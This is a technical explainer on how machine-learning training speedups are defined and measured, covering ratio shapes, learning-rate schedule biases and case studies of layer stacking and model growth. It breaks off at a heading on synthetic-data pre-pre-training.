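# Measuring training speedups in machine learning: steps-to-threshold ratios, constant multipliers and fixed savings

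## How a training speedup is defined and how it can change with the length of a run

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to improve those predictions on a large collection of documents. By 2023, training a leading model took hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time and millions of dollars (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023, *No Train No Gain*). Researchers therefore look for ways to reach the same quality with less time and money, such as a new optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes), a new architecture, better data, or a method for training a small model first and enlarging it later.

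Researchers usually summarize a faster training method with one number. A method that is "1.5 times faster" reached some level of quality with two thirds of the steps, data or computation that an older method, the baseline, needed. This number comes from one comparison at one level of quality, so it does not show what would happen in a run ten times as long. The method might still need two thirds of the baseline's resources. It might have saved a fixed amount of training near the start, which would hardly matter in a longer run. Or its advantage might grow. Anyone planning a large run based on small tests needs to know which of these is true.

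### Loss, steps, tokens and compute

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Both depend on the text and the token vocabulary. *ZEMA* (2026), which introduces an optimizer of that name, therefore warns that its perplexities, computed with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, cannot be compared with those from other tokenizers.

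In each training step, the model processes one batch of text and the optimizer updates the parameters once. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) uses batches of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens per step, so training on 100 billion tokens takes about 191,000 steps. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). It is commonly approximated as 6NT for a model with N parameters trained on T tokens, so training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 6×10^20 FLOPs.

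The learning rate sets the size of each parameter change. Most schedules raise it during a short warmup and then lower it, often gradually over the rest of the run, to a small fraction of its peak or to zero. This lowering, called learning-rate decay, accounts for a good part of the final drop in loss.

Loss falls fast at first and slowly later. A power law describes the curve well over a wide range:

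L(D) = E + B·D^(-β)

Here D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that the curve approaches as D grows without limit, and B and β are constants fitted to measured losses. The difference L − E is the reducible loss. With β = 0.3, halving the reducible loss takes about ten times as many tokens (2^(1/0.3)).

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller version to more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters:

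L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text. The second, A/N^α, is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by stopping after finitely many steps on a finite sample. The first two terms are constant for a model of fixed size, so its loss cannot fall below E + A/N^α, and this floor differs between model sizes.

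### The speedup ratio

Fix a threshold ℓ, a loss that both methods must reach. Let T_b(ℓ) be what the baseline spends to reach it and T_m(ℓ) what the new method spends. The speedup ratio is

S(ℓ) = T_b(ℓ) / T_m(ℓ)

Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, defines speedup the same way, as the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach the target divided by the amount the method needs. This ratio has several names. Everett and Qiu call it a "token multiplier" when the resource is tokens, and Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, call it a "compute multiplier" when the resource is FLOPs.

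Work on the history of AI progress tends to use the term "compute-equivalent gain", or CEG. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the CEG function from a CEG multiplier. The function f compares two algorithms at every scale. Training with the new algorithm on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with the old one on compute C. A CEG multiplier is the function's value at a single compute budget, f(C₀). Nearly every published speedup is a CEG multiplier or its equivalent in tokens or steps, but readers tend to treat it as if it applied at every scale.

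The CEG function takes the baseline's compute as its argument, whereas Everett and Qiu plot their multiplier against the length of the new method's run. If the new method needs 66.7 billion tokens where the baseline needs 100 billion, the ratio is 1.5 "at 100 billion" by the first convention and "at 66.7 billion" by the second. The choice makes no difference when the ratio is constant, but when the ratio changes with scale, two correct curves can look shifted against each other.

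The choice of resource matters much more. Steps are a fair unit only if both methods use the same batch size and take the same time per step. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps for the same tokens. Xu describes an optimizer that saves 20% of the tokens but adds 5% to the time per step, so its speedup is 1.25× in tokens and 1.19× in time. The time per step also depends on the implementation. A step of the optimizer in *ZEMA* takes 1.046 times as long as a step of AdamW, the standard optimizer, in an efficient implementation and 1.59 times as long in a direct one. A hypothetical 1.5× speedup in steps would therefore be 1.43× in time with the efficient code and 0.94×, a slowdown, with the direct code.

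Every unit has drawbacks. As Kaddour and colleagues point out, FLOP counts leave out memory access and how well the work runs in parallel, and clock time fluctuates even on one machine. They propose "reference system time", which multiplies the number of steps, wherever they ran, by the time per step measured once on a reference machine. This makes results from different clusters comparable, although the ratio holds for the reference machine and could differ on another.

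### Resource saved and loss gained

On a plot of loss against tokens, the speedup ratio compares the two curves horizontally, by the number of tokens each needs to reach the same loss. Papers often report the vertical gap instead, which is the difference in loss after the same number of tokens. The two measures are easy to confuse, and one can grow while the other shrinks as a run gets longer.

Suppose that a method's loss is always lower than the baseline's by the same amount δ. To reach a threshold with reducible loss r = ℓ − E, the baseline needs (B/r)^(1/β) tokens. The method arrives when the baseline would still be at ℓ + δ, which is after (B/(r + δ))^(1/β) tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

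S = (1 + δ/r)^(1/β)

When the gap between two loss curves stays constant, the speedup grows over the run. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the speedup is 1.37× at a reducible loss of 0.5 and 1.84× at 0.25, which the baseline needs about ten times as many steps to reach.

The reverse case, in which the loss curves converge while the speedup stays constant, misleads more people. If a method always needs 1/k of the baseline's tokens to reach a given loss, its loss after D tokens equals the baseline's after kD. When the baseline's reducible loss is proportional to D^(-β), the gap between their losses after D tokens is a fixed share, 1 − k^(-β), of that reducible loss. For k = 1.5 and β = 0.3, the share is 11.5%, so the gap is 0.057 when the baseline's reducible loss is 0.5 and 0.029 when it is 0.25. The method still saves a third of the tokens at both points. Converging loss curves alone are therefore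 not evidence that a speedup is fading.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) converts losses into compute to measure how much of a capability a model has lost, because a raw loss difference means different things on different datasets and at different model sizes. Its "compute ratio" is the number of steps the baseline needs to reach the observed loss, divided by the number it needs to reach its own final loss.

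The exponent in the conversion must match the quantity on the horizontal axis. The value of 0.3 used above is typical when only the number of tokens grows. When model size and data grow together in the best proportion, loss falls more slowly with compute. Gundlach and colleagues use Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to find that the compute needed to reach a loss L is proportional to (L − 1.69)^(-6.5), which gives an exponent of about 0.154. On that curve, a loss gap of 0.05 at a reducible loss of 0.5 corresponds to a 1.86× difference in compute, compared with 1.37× in the token example.

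### Four shapes

Each threshold gives a pair of values, T_b and T_m. Different kinds of speedup correspond to different functions from T_b to T_m.

The simplest rule is a constant multiplier, T_m = T_b/k, where the ratio k is the same at every threshold. This rule holds when a method lowers the constant B in the power law without changing the exponent or the floor. The ratio is then (B_b/B_m)^(1/β), which does not depend on the threshold. Because 1/β is large, small changes in B have a large effect on the ratio. With β = 0.3, an 11.5% cut in B gives a 1.5× speedup.

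A fixed saving follows the rule T_m = T_b − s. Such a method brings the model early to a state that the baseline reaches only after s more tokens, and from there both learn at the same pace. The ratio is

S = T_b / (T_b − s)

and it falls towards 1 as the run gets longer. It is very large just above T_b = s, which flatters the method in short tests. At or below s the rule would have the method reach the threshold with no training at all, so it can describe a real method only from some point onwards.

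Some methods cost something up front and then learn faster: T_m = T_b/k + c. The ratio is

S = k / (1 + kc/T_b)

If a method loses c steps at the start and then trains k times as fast as the baseline, its speedup starts below 1, reaches 1 when the baseline needs T_b = kc/(k − 1) steps, and approaches k but never reaches it. A short test therefore understates the method's long-run benefit or leads to its rejection. Learning-rate warmup behaves in roughly this way. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) compares warmups of different lengths and finds that at high learning rates a longer one can start out worse and end up better, with the order reversing after both warmups are over. The initial loss arises because a linear warmup over W steps adds up to only W/2 steps at the full rate. Even a large initial loss can be worthwhile. The paper's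 best run with a 100-million-parameter model used 50,000 of its 128,000 steps for warmup. In the paper's theory, the later benefit depends on the length of the run in a more complicated way than a constant k, so the formula fits warmup only loosely.

The remaining shape comes from a changed exponent. Let the two methods share a floor but have exponents β_b and β_m. Setting their reducible losses equal and solving for T_m gives

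T_m = (B_m/B_b)^(1/β_m) · T_b^(β_b/β_m)

so that

S = (B_b/B_m)^(1/β_m) · T_b^(1 − β_b/β_m)

The ratio is a power of the amount of the resource the baseline uses. The same algebra holds for compute, with the exponents of the loss-compute curves in place of β. If the new method has the larger exponent, its ratio grows without limit, though often slowly. For example, raising β from 0.30 to 0.33 multiplies the ratio by 1.23 for every tenfold increase in tokens. Chen and colleagues report that an architecture that adds layers during training gives a speedup of 1.55× at 10^20 FLOPs and a projected 2.7× at 10^25. They also note that methods improve the constant more often than the exponent.

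Suppose a baseline trains on 100 billion tokens and a new method reaches the same final loss after 66.7 billion, a speedup of 1.5×. All four shapes fit this result, so this measurement alone can't show which one is right. Two of the shapes have an extra free parameter, and for these the table assumes k = 2 for the method with a setup cost and an exponent of 0.33 rather than 0.30 for the changed exponent.

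| Shape | Rule for T_m | Ratio at T_b = 50B | Ratio at 100B | Ratio at 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier | T_b/1.5 | 1.50× | 1.50× | 1.50× |
| Fixed saving | T_b − 33.3B | 3.00× | 1.50× | 1.03× |
| Multiplier with setup cost | T_b/2 + 16.7B | 1.20× | 1.50× | 1.94× |
| Changed exponent | proportional to T_b^0.91 | 1.41× | 1.50× | 1.85× |

In the run of 1,000 billion tokens, the constant multiplier saves 333 billion tokens and the fixed saving still saves 33 billion, a tenfold difference between methods that can both be described as "1.5× faster". The shorter run is also misleading, because at 50 billion tokens the method that helps least in a long run looks twice as good as any of the others.

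### Two meanings of "multiplicative"

People call a speedup multiplicative when its ratio stays the same at every threshold. They also use the word for the assumption that the ratios of several methods multiply when one run uses them all, so a 2× algorithm and a 3× algorithm would together give a 6× speedup. Gundlach and colleagues describe this second assumption as the conventional one.

Neither property implies the other. Two methods that each have a constant ratio of 1.5× have a combined ratio of 2.25× if they act independently, but only 1.5× if they remove the same inefficiency, because the second method then has nothing left to remove. Now suppose two methods each save a fixed 33.3 billion tokens and the savings add. Against a baseline of 100 billion tokens, each method alone has a ratio of 1.5×, but together they leave 33.3 billion tokens to train, a ratio of 3×, which is more than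 the product. Against a baseline of 1,000 billion tokens, the combined ratio is 1.07×. Gundlach and colleagues found that the components they combined in their own tests were sub-multiplicative, meaning that the combined ratio was less than the product of the individual ratios.

The two questions also need different experiments. Testing whether one ratio is constant requires measuring one method at many thresholds. Testing whether ratios multiply requires running the methods separately and together, with a threshold that all the runs reach. This matters when someone estimates "effective compute" by multiplying physical compute by several speedups, because that calculation is valid only if each ratio is constant and the ratios multiply.

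### Thresholds the baseline cannot reach

All four shapes assume that both methods can reach the threshold, but sometimes the baseline cannot. Gundlach and colleagues put the constants of the formula for L(N, D) at E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, the loss of a model with one billion parameters cannot fall below about 2.04, however many tokens it is trained on, whereas a model with ten billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.0 after about two trillion tokens. If the baseline is the smaller model, T_b and the ratio do not exist at a threshold of 2.0. It is more accurate to call the CEG function undefined there than to call the speedup infinite.

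If a method has a lower floor than the baseline, the ratio grows without limit as ℓ approaches the baseline's floor from above, because T_b does. The constant loss gap was an example, since a method whose loss is always lower by δ also has a floor lower by δ. A rising ratio can therefore come from a better exponent, a lower floor, or both, as Everett and Qiu acknowledge about their own results. If a method starts fast but has a higher floor than the baseline, its ratio will drop below 1 and then towards zero.

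Few studies have the data needed to tell an exponent from a floor. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a new way of encoding the positions of words, fits a curve with three free parameters to models at five scales. It describes the fitted floor as "weakly identified", meaning that random variation between runs can shift it.

Leaving out the floor does not solve the problem of low thresholds. Roland and colleagues leave it out on purpose, so that every positive loss corresponds to a finite number of baseline steps. This does little harm within the range of losses the baseline passed through, but it can cause large errors beyond that range. Suppose the true floor is 1.7, the baseline stands at 2.2 and β is 0.3. A power law without a floor, matched to the level and slope of the curve at that point, predicts that the baseline would reach a loss of 1.7 with about 44 times its current compute, when in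 fact it would never reach it.

### Reading the shape from a plot

The rules for T_m suggest a direct test. Choose many thresholds, find T_b and T_m for each, and plot T_m on the vertical axis against T_b on the horizontal one. The first three shapes are all straight lines:

T_m = T_b/k + c

The slope is 1/k, where k is the multiplier. The intercept c is the amount that does not depend on the length of the run. It is zero for a pure multiplier, positive for a setup overhead, and negative for a fixed saving, which also has a slope of 1. A method with a slope below 1 and a negative intercept combines a constant multiplier with a fixed saving, so its ratio falls towards k rather than 1 as runs get longer.

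In the example, the measurement at 100 billion tokens gives only one point, which many lines could pass through. Measuring at a second threshold, which the baseline reaches at 50 billion tokens, distinguishes a constant multiplier from a fixed saving. If the method needs 33.3 billion tokens to reach that threshold, the line has a slope of two thirds and passes through the origin, so the speedup is a constant multiplier. If it needs 16.7 billion, the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −33.3 billion, so the method saves a fixed number of tokens.

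The thresholds should be far apart, because the two candidates differ by under 7 billion tokens at a baseline length of 80 billion and by 300 billion at 1,000 billion. The loss curve is so flat that noise can hide the smaller difference. With β = 0.3, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the estimated number of tokens by about 7% when the reducible loss is 0.5 and by about 14% when it is 0.25.

A changed exponent makes the plot of T_m against T_b curve slightly. In the last row of the table, the method needs 35.5 billion tokens at T_b = 50 billion and 541 billion at T_b = 1,000 billion. A straight line through those two points has a slope of 0.53 and an intercept of about 9 billion, which looks like a constant multiplier of 1.88× with a small fixed overhead. At T_b = 100 billion, the line is within 5 billion tokens of the true value. The two descriptions differ noticeably only in longer runs.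 At T_b = 10,000 billion, the line still predicts a speedup of 1.88×, while the power law gives 2.28×. Logarithmic axes make the difference easier to see, because a changed exponent gives a straight line with slope β_b/β_m and a constant multiplier gives one with slope 1. A fixed saving gives a curve that rises toward the diagonal T_m = T_b.

Everett and Qiu publish a similar plot with the axes swapped, showing how much training the baseline would need against how much the new optimizer used. Points above the diagonal favour the new optimizer. They use dotted lines where the threshold is below the best loss the baseline reached, because T_b there is extrapolated from a fitted formula. This practice is worth copying because the largest ratios in a paper tend to fall in that region.

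The method of interpolating between measured points also affects the multiplier. Loss-compute curves are convex, so a straight line between two measured points lies above the true curve. Reading the baseline's compute off that line overestimates it and, as *LeRoPE* warns, also overestimates the multiplier. If the baseline's runs are ten times apart in compute and β is 0.3, the straight line almost doubles the ratio for a threshold halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. With runs a factor of two apart, it adds 8%. Interpolating the logarithm of the reducible loss against the logarithm of compute avoids the error if the floor is known.

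### Why each point needs a finished run

The plot needs many thresholds. Training each method once and recording when its loss crosses each threshold gives wrong answers with most learning-rate schedules, although it takes the least compute.

The common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave, stretched to the planned length of the run. Halfway through, the learning rate is still high and the parameters are still fluctuating, so the loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that treating such intermediate losses as final had affected an influential result by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who used one fixed schedule for all their models. Losses recorded well before the end of a 130-billion-token cosine schedule overestimate the loss a shorter run would reach. The mistake made short runs look worse than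 they are and contributed to the conclusion that extra compute should go mostly into larger models and only a little into more data.

The bias in speedup ratios usually favours the new method. Suppose a method finishes a run of 100 billion tokens with its learning rate fully decayed, and the baseline's curve comes from a run planned for 200 billion. If the baseline passes the method's final loss at 150 billion tokens, the ratio is 1.5×. But if the baseline's schedule had been 100 billion tokens long, it might have finished at the same loss, with a true ratio of 1. Kaddour and colleagues describe a subtler form of this bias. Two methods train for the same number of steps and finish with similar losses, but one takes less time per step and finishes sooner. Its inventors declare a speedup, although the baseline's learning rate is still high when the faster method finishes. A baseline whose schedule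 ended at that time might have done about as well. Several of the papers whose methods Kaddour and colleagues retested had made comparisons of this kind. They recommend fixing the budget in one unit, decaying the learning rate in that same unit, and measuring at the end.

*ZEMA* compares two optimizers at intermediate checkpoints, using a cosine schedule that spans 3.2 billion tokens. The loss at 0.4 billion tokens therefore differs from what a run of that length would reach, but *ZEMA* argues that the comparison is unaffected because both optimizers share the schedule. This is right for comparing two unfinished runs, but it does not show which optimizer would reach the lower loss in a finished run of 0.4 billion tokens. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, observed loss curves of different optimizers crossing several times during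 learning-rate decay, so the ranking at a checkpoint may not hold at the end of the run.

A shared learning-rate schedule also distorts how the measured speedup changes with the length of a run. Where decay makes both loss curves drop steeply, they cross many thresholds within a short span of steps, so T_b and T_m lie close together and their ratio moves towards 1. The schedule alone can therefore make a constant multiplier look like a fixed saving.

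Training a separate run for every length is safe but takes a lot of compute. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes an alternative that takes less, in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only in a short final phase, the cooldown. With a model of 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the final loss of a well-tuned cosine schedule almost exactly. A cooldown can start from any saved checkpoint, so one long run at a constant rate can branch into many finished runs of different lengths. One test in the paper trained a model for 200,000 steps and added a cooldown every 20,000. If each cooldown takes up the last fifth of its run, the ten endpoints take about 380,000 steps in all, compared with 1.1 million for ten runs from scratch. If the baseline and the new method are both trained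 this way, the endpoints give ten points on the plot of T_m against T_b, and each method needs only about twice as many steps as its longest run.

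## Layer stacking: a speedup that falls as training continues

Layer stacking builds a deep model from a shallow one. It is a type of model growth, a family of methods that begin training with a small model and enlarge it as training continues. Stacking relies on the structure of the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A Transformer passes text through a sequence of layers that all have the same shape, so a trained layer fits into any position in the sequence.

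In the version that Gong and colleagues introduced in 2019, training a 16-layer model can start with only four layers. After some training, a copy of those four layers goes on top of the originals, and training continues with eight layers. A second doubling produces the full 16-layer model, which trains until the end. Gong and colleagues attributed the method's success to lower and upper layers attending to the text in much the same way.

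Stacking can save compute in two ways. Training steps take less compute on a shallow model, and the copied layers may be a better starting point for the deep model than random weights. Training a quarter-depth model on 10 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training the full model on 2.5 billion, so the shallow steps save at most the compute needed to train the full model on 7.5 billion tokens. Any larger saving has to come from the deep model learning faster after the copying.

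### What remained of the claimed gains in 2023

Kaddour and colleagues retested stacking along with five other methods meant to speed up training. They trained two small models, a 120-million-parameter BERT and T5-Base, to fill in missing text. Each run had a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours in reference system time, on one consumer graphics card for BERT and one data-centre GPU for T5. The learning-rate schedule followed elapsed time, so the decay was complete in every run, including the baseline's, when the budget ran out.

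Most of the gains disappeared. Layer dropping, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, ended with a higher training loss than the baseline. Two other methods are meant to pick the most useful training examples. Selective backprop favours examples with a high loss, and RHO loss favours those on which the model does much worse than a small helper model. After 24 hours on BERT, their validation losses were 2.18 and 2.16, against 2.10 for the baseline. The time spent picking examples explains part of the gap. When Kaddour and colleagues did not count that time in a 12-hour test, RHO loss reached 2.19, slightly better than the baseline's 2.21, but selective backprop was still worse at 2.23. The optimizers Lion and Sophia did not beat AdamW on downstream tasks either.

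Stacking did best and was the only method with a lower training loss than the baseline for both models at every budget, but the gap had almost closed at 24 hours. If the speedup were a constant multiplier and loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.3, the gap would shrink by only about a third when the budget quadrupled. The gap shrank much more than that, which suggests that the speedup fell as training continued.

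The T5 scores on a test of following written instructions allow a rough check:

| Budget | Baseline score | Stacking score | Time the baseline needs for stacking's score | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 | 12 to 24 hours | 2 to 4 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 | 12 to 24 hours | 1 to 2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 | 12 to 24 hours | below 1 |

At 24 hours the baseline leads by 0.6 points, while repeated runs vary by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Kaddour and colleagues call this lead significant, so on this test stacking went from a large speedup to a slowdown. BERT's downstream scores show no clear pattern. At 24 hours stacking scored 79.4 on GLUE, against 78.3 ± 1.1 for the baseline, and 58.7 on SuperGLUE, against 58.6.

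These were short runs of small models, and one day on one GPU is far less computation than training a large language model takes. The retest cast doubt on whether stacking helps in long runs, but it did not settle the question.

### Larger models and longer runs

Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, cite that doubt as one reason for testing growth at a larger scale. They first sorted existing growth methods by whether the new parameters are copied from old ones, produced by a learned mapping from old ones, set to zero, or drawn at random. Each of these "growth operators" can add layers or widen existing ones. They then grew models from 400 million parameters to 1.1 billion after 10 billion tokens of training, and continued training until total compute matched that of a baseline trained on 100 billion tokens.

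Speedup here is the ratio of baseline compute to method compute, minus one, so a 50% speedup means the baseline used 1.5 times as much compute. Adding layers by copying existing ones gave a speedup of 49.1%. Setting the new layers with a learned mapping gave 48.6%, and setting them to zeros gave 46.6%, but random new layers slowed training. None of the four ways of widening the model beat the baseline. Copying whole stacks of layers was the simplest method and worked best, so the larger experiments used only that.

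It is not obvious why stacking works. A stacked model does not compute the same function as the shallow one it came from, and its loss jumps right after the copying. Many growth methods are designed to avoid such a jump. Du and colleagues found that the jump does little harm, and that mixing 20% random noise into the copied weights helped slightly. But the shallow model needs some training before it is copied. Stacking an untrained model performed about like ordinary training, whereas one billion tokens of training before the copying was already enough for a clear speedup.

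In the main result, which used models with 7 billion parameters, the baseline trained on 300 billion tokens. The stacked model reached the same loss with compute equivalent to 194 billion tokens, including the shallow model's training. This is a speedup of 54.6% (300/194 − 1), or a 35% saving in compute.

### How many tokens the longest run saved

The best test of whether the speedup fades is Du and colleagues' training of a 410-million-parameter model for 750 billion tokens, nearly 100 times the amount usually recommended for its size. They report a speedup of 53.1% at 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion. These token counts must be the baseline's, because if they were the stacked model's, a 31.0% speedup at 700 billion would require a baseline loss at 917 billion, past the end of the run.

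The stacked model's token count, in tokens of equal compute, is the baseline's tokens divided by the ratio. The table gives this count for all the runs with published figures.

| Model | Baseline tokens | Tokens per parameter | Reported speedup | Stacked model's tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 400B | 980 | 53.1% | 261B | 139B |
| 410M | 700B | 1,710 | 31.0% | 534B | 166B |
| 3B | 180B | 60 | 48.6% | 121B | 59B |
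| 3B | 240B | 80 | 54.5% | 155B | 85B |
| 7B | 160B | 23 | 40.8% | 114B | 46B |
| 7B | 220B | 31 | 55.3% | 142B | 78B |
| 7B | 280B | 40 | 53.8% | 182B | 98B |
| 7B | 300B | 43 | 54.6% | 194B | 106B |

For the 410M model, as the baseline goes from 400 billion to 700 billion tokens, the stacked model needs another 273 billion to match it. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of about −103 billion, which fits a fixed saving of roughly 100 billion tokens plus a multiplier of 1.1×. The measured speedup at 700 billion tokens is 31%, much closer to the 25% that a pure fixed saving of 139 billion tokens would have given than to the 53% expected from a constant multiplier. If the same line continued to 8 trillion tokens, the speedup there would be about 11%.

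Du and colleagues concluded instead that the acceleration is sustainable. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the gap in loss between the two models, extended it to 8 trillion tokens, which is more than ten times the length of the run, and projected that a worthwhile gap would remain. But a remaining gap doesn't show that the speedup ratio is constant, because a fixed saving would also leave one. By the constants given earlier for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the gap at 8 trillion tokens would be 0.0006 with a fixed saving of 166 billion tokens and 0.011 with a constant 1.53× speedup. Only the size of the gap distinguishes the two cases, and the run was too short to measure it at that point.

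The slope-and-intercept result is fragile. The line was fitted to only two points, so the fit is no evidence that the relation is linear. The loss curve is also very flat this late in training, so small errors in loss can change the result. By the same constants, an error of 0.003 in the loss comparison at 700 billion tokens would turn the result into a pure fixed saving, and one of 0.009 would turn it into a constant multiplier. Averaging over many batches can bring the noise below these levels, but the paper gives no error bars for these speedups.

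Some of the fall from 53% to 31% could also be an artefact of the learning-rate schedule. Du and colleagues list incomplete cosine schedules among their limitations, because they planned long runs and trained until higher-priority jobs interrupted them. The comparison at 700 billion tokens matches the baseline, late in its schedule, with the stacked model at 534 billion. If both followed the same cosine, the baseline had the lower learning rate, which reduces its loss and moves the ratio towards 1. This effect may well have been stronger at 700 billion tokens than at 400 billion.

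The speedup does not fall for the larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the saving grew from 46 to 106 billion tokens as the baseline went from 160 to 300 billion. Had it stayed at 46 billion, the final speedup would have been 18% instead of 54.6%. From 220 billion tokens onwards, the points lie close to a line through the origin with a multiplier of 1.53×. But the larger models were trained on far fewer tokens relative to their size, at most 80 per parameter, compared with 980 and 1,710 for the small model. The most natural reading is that stacking acts like a constant multiplier over ordinary run lengths and that its savings level off when a model trains far longer. However, this reading relies on comparing models of different sizes, and nobody has published a 7-billion-parameter stacking run long enough to test it.

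All of these savings, from 46 to 166 billion tokens, far exceed the 7.5 billion that early steps using less compute could account for, so stacking must change how the deep model learns. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) offers a possible reason. In ordinary Transformers, many layers in the second half contribute little to the output, and models that grew gradually make better use of them. This could give a lasting advantage, which a head start alone would not.

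### Growth results from 2025 and 2026

The cleanest recent measurement avoids the problem of unfinished schedules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiX-V1*, grew two models to one and a half times their depth, from 12 to 18 layers and from 16 to 24, and compared them with models that had the final depth from the start. They used a constant learning rate and branched off a finished decay run at about 17, 34, 67 and 101 billion tokens. The compute of the grown models includes everything spent before the growth. The fitted curves, with compute C in petaFLOP/s-days, are

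L = 2.426·C^(-0.0597) from scratch

L = 2.394·C^(-0.0597) with growth

The ratio of the constants, raised to the power 1/0.0597, gives a speedup of 1.25×, or 20% less compute. This is good evidence that a gain remains after careful accounting, though a smaller one than 54.6%. Wu and colleagues required both curves to have the same exponent, and neither curve has a floor, so the fit could only return a constant multiplier. Fitting a separate exponent to each curve would have tested whether the speedup is constant.

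Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, did test the exponent, in a study with more than 450 runs. They varied both the tokens D₁ used before growth and the tokens D₂ used after it, and found that the loss follows

L = A·D₁^(-α₁)·D₂^(-α₂ + α₃·log D₁) + E

More training before growth lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, which is the first factor. It also makes the exponent of D₂ smaller, so the grown model improves more slowly. Omitting that interaction term almost triples the fitting error for a twofold stack. A model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters had a lower loss at small D₂ than a model trained from scratch on the same D₂ tokens, but the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it as D₂ increased. This happened even though the comparison favoured the grown model by not counting its first-stage training.

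A ratio below 1 is worse than a fixed saving. The formula holds only within limits. It also predicts that grown models with less training before growth should eventually perform best, but runs with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter were too noisy to confirm this. Still, the formula suggests another explanation for the contrast in the table above. Du and colleagues trained every shallow model on 10 billion tokens, roughly 100 tokens per parameter for the base of the 410M model and 6 for the base of the 7B model. The 410M run started from a much more heavily trained base, so its advantage should fade sooner.

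The measured speedup depends as much on which compute is counted as on the length of training. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies the growth of existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Growing one from 17 to 70 billion parameters gave 10.6% higher accuracy than training from scratch with the same *additional* compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the smaller model, so it is right for someone who already has that model but does not show a speedup for someone starting from nothing. In a smaller experiment with a fixed *total* compute budget, growth matched or slightly beat training from scratch, but did worse when it happened very late.

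The same study found that once the base has trained past the compute-optimal point, duplicating each layer in place gives a lower loss than stacking. By then the size of the weights rises with depth. Duplicating in place keeps that pattern, while stacking puts an early layer with small weights directly on top of a late one with large weights. Du and colleagues had found that stacking did better with bases trained on 10 billion tokens, and Wu and colleagues saw no clear advantage for either method.

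The largest claimed gain is reported in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025), where a model trains with one layer, or none between its input and output, for 80% of the run before the rest are added. A 60-layer model with 7 billion parameters finished within 0.2% of the loss of ordinary training and, according to the paper, used about a fifth of the compute. By the paper's formula, ordinary training uses about 4.6 times as much compute as this method when the model starts with 0.15 billion parameters. For a 124-million-parameter model the ratio is only 2.2, because the zero-layer version still has 39 million parameters.

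Unlike in the 410M run, the speedup from this method could rise as training gets longer. After growth, the loss takes time to meet the curve of ordinary training. Bu measured this catch-up period at about 16 billion tokens in a 12-layer model, whether growth came 10% or 60% of the way through. If the period stays fixed, a longer run can spend a larger share of its steps on the tiny model, which raises the speedup. The method then acts as a multiplier with a fixed overhead. With the last 10% of steps reserved for learning-rate decay, the ratio could approach but not reach 10×. Bu also reports better exponents than ordinary training for models of up to 2 billion parameters, with gains of 3 to 5×.

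The result depends on the learning-rate schedule. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, the 12-layer model could grow as late as about 80% of the way through training and still catch up. With a cosine schedule, growing at around 50% was already too late, because too little of the learning rate was left for the new layers. The result is consistent with Liew and Kato, who also found that growth wins when the second stage is short. Here the second stage is only a fifth of the run. Most of the tests used a single dataset of web text and a variant of the Muon optimizer. No other group's results above come near 5×.

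The newer work therefore gives no single number to replace the falling speedup of the 410M run. Growing a lightly trained model gives a moderate gain at ordinary run lengths, but growing a heavily trained model can end in a net loss if training then continues for a long time. Growing very late may give a gain that rises with the length of the run. A company that plans to stack layers in a run of several trillion tokens cannot take its multiplier from any of these experiments, so it would need to run its own tests with its intended schedule and amount of training before growth.

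## Training first on synthetic data: fixed saving or lasting multiplier

Layer stacking gives a deep model a better starting point by copying layers that have already learned something. Pre-pre-training is meant to do this with artificial data instead of copied layers. The model has its full size from the beginning, but it trains briefly on sequences generated by a program, such as strings of brackets, before it trains on ordinary text. The sequences contain no words or facts. They are meant to teach general skills that the model would otherwise have to learn from text, such as keeping track of something that appeared much earlier.

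The synthetic phase gives a fixed saving if it only brings forward skills the model would soon have learned from text anyway, and a lasting multiplier if it makes the model learn faster throughout. A lasting multiplier would take very little compute to obtain.

### Bracket languages

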